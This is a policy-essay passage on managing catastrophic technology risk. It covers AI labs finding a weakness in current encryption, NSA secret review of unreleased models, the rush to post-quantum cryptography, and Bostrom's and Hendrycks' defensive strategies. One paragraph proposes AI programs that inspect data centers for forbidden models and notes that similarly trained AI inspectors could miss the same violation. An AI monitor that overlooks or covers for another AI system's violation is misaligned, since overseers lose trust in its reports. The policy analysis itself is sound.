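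The two companies' separate discoveries support her second point, since a weakness that two teams found within months is probably within reach of a third. They are weaker evidence of how soon a Chinese team would find it, because Anthropic and OpenAI have similar models and far more computing power than most rivals. Her argument also doesn't fully resolve the worry about theft, because a discovery has to be made before anyone can steal it. But without the discovery, defenders would have had less reason to hurry.

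A pause would also concentrate power. The NSA, whose job includes breaking foreign codes, would oversee the few people allowed to study new ways of breaking them. VandeHei compares the agency's wider role to "a secret regulatory regime", in which the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. VandeHei considers this smart and proactive, but outsiders can't check whether a secret regulator blocks the right models or uses what it learns for its own ends.

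Both sides agree on replacing the vulnerable encryption. On December 2 the NSA urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics designed to withstand quantum computers. Eight technology companies called for the same move that day, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

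Replacing the vulnerable systems faster helps however many rivals there are. If a rival would need two years on average to find the weakness independently, with a constant chance of success each month, it would have a 22 percent chance of finding it within six months and a 78 percent chance within three years. A pause in American research changes these figures only if it prevents theft or slows the rival in some other way. Faster replacement can't protect messages that someone has already recorded, and the new systems may have weaknesses too. Goldwasser notes that Anthropic has published a new quantum attack on some related schemes, though it would take astronomical resources to threaten the systems in use.

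### Making each actor less dangerous

New encryption makes attackers less dangerous without reducing their number. In the invented example above, four actors with a 2 percent conflict risk per pair face a total risk of 14.5 percent. Halving the number of actors would lower the total to 7 percent. Cutting the risk per pair to a quarter of its original level would lower the total to 5.5 percent, without any actor having to defeat or disarm another.

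Better defense can work against accidents and people who can't be deterred, as well as calculating enemies. Bostrom wants societies to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protection comes first. For example, he would encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks and discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, which might make nuclear power slightly cheaper but would make bombs easier to build.

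Some defenses can make war more likely because they protect an attacker from retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the superpowers limited missile defenses by treaty in 1972 because such defenses could have upset the balance between them. Even a vaccine could have this effect if only the country that made the pathogen had it. Sharing a defense with everyone avoids the problem.

Tracing attacks more reliably mainly deters actors who fear punishment, and in Baliga and colleagues' model, some improvements in tracing backfire. But tracing is much less intrusive than watching everyone, since investigators need to study only the attacks that occur. It can also clear an innocent country that would otherwise face retaliation.

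Slower decisions help most against false alarms. If investigators have an even chance of exposing a false alarm in each ten-minute period, a government that must decide within ten minutes will believe half of them, while one that can wait an hour will believe fewer than 2 percent. Any government whose forces can survive an attack could adopt a waiting period without a treaty.

Inspections could make rivals less afraid of one another. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI program could examine a data center's code and report only whether the site was building a forbidden model, without revealing secrets. Each side would still have to trust the program, and two AI systems with similar training might miss the same violation.

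Changing what people want would probably help less. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization would lower the risk from an easy weapon by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows whether devastation would take one such person or thousands, and halving their number would prevent it only if the number needed falls between the old total and the new one.

A pathogen that one person could make and release would be dangerous even if nearly everyone were careful, so some limits on access would still be necessary. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. This would also reduce the number of capable actors, but inspectors would only have to watch those companies instead of everyone who could buy a machine.
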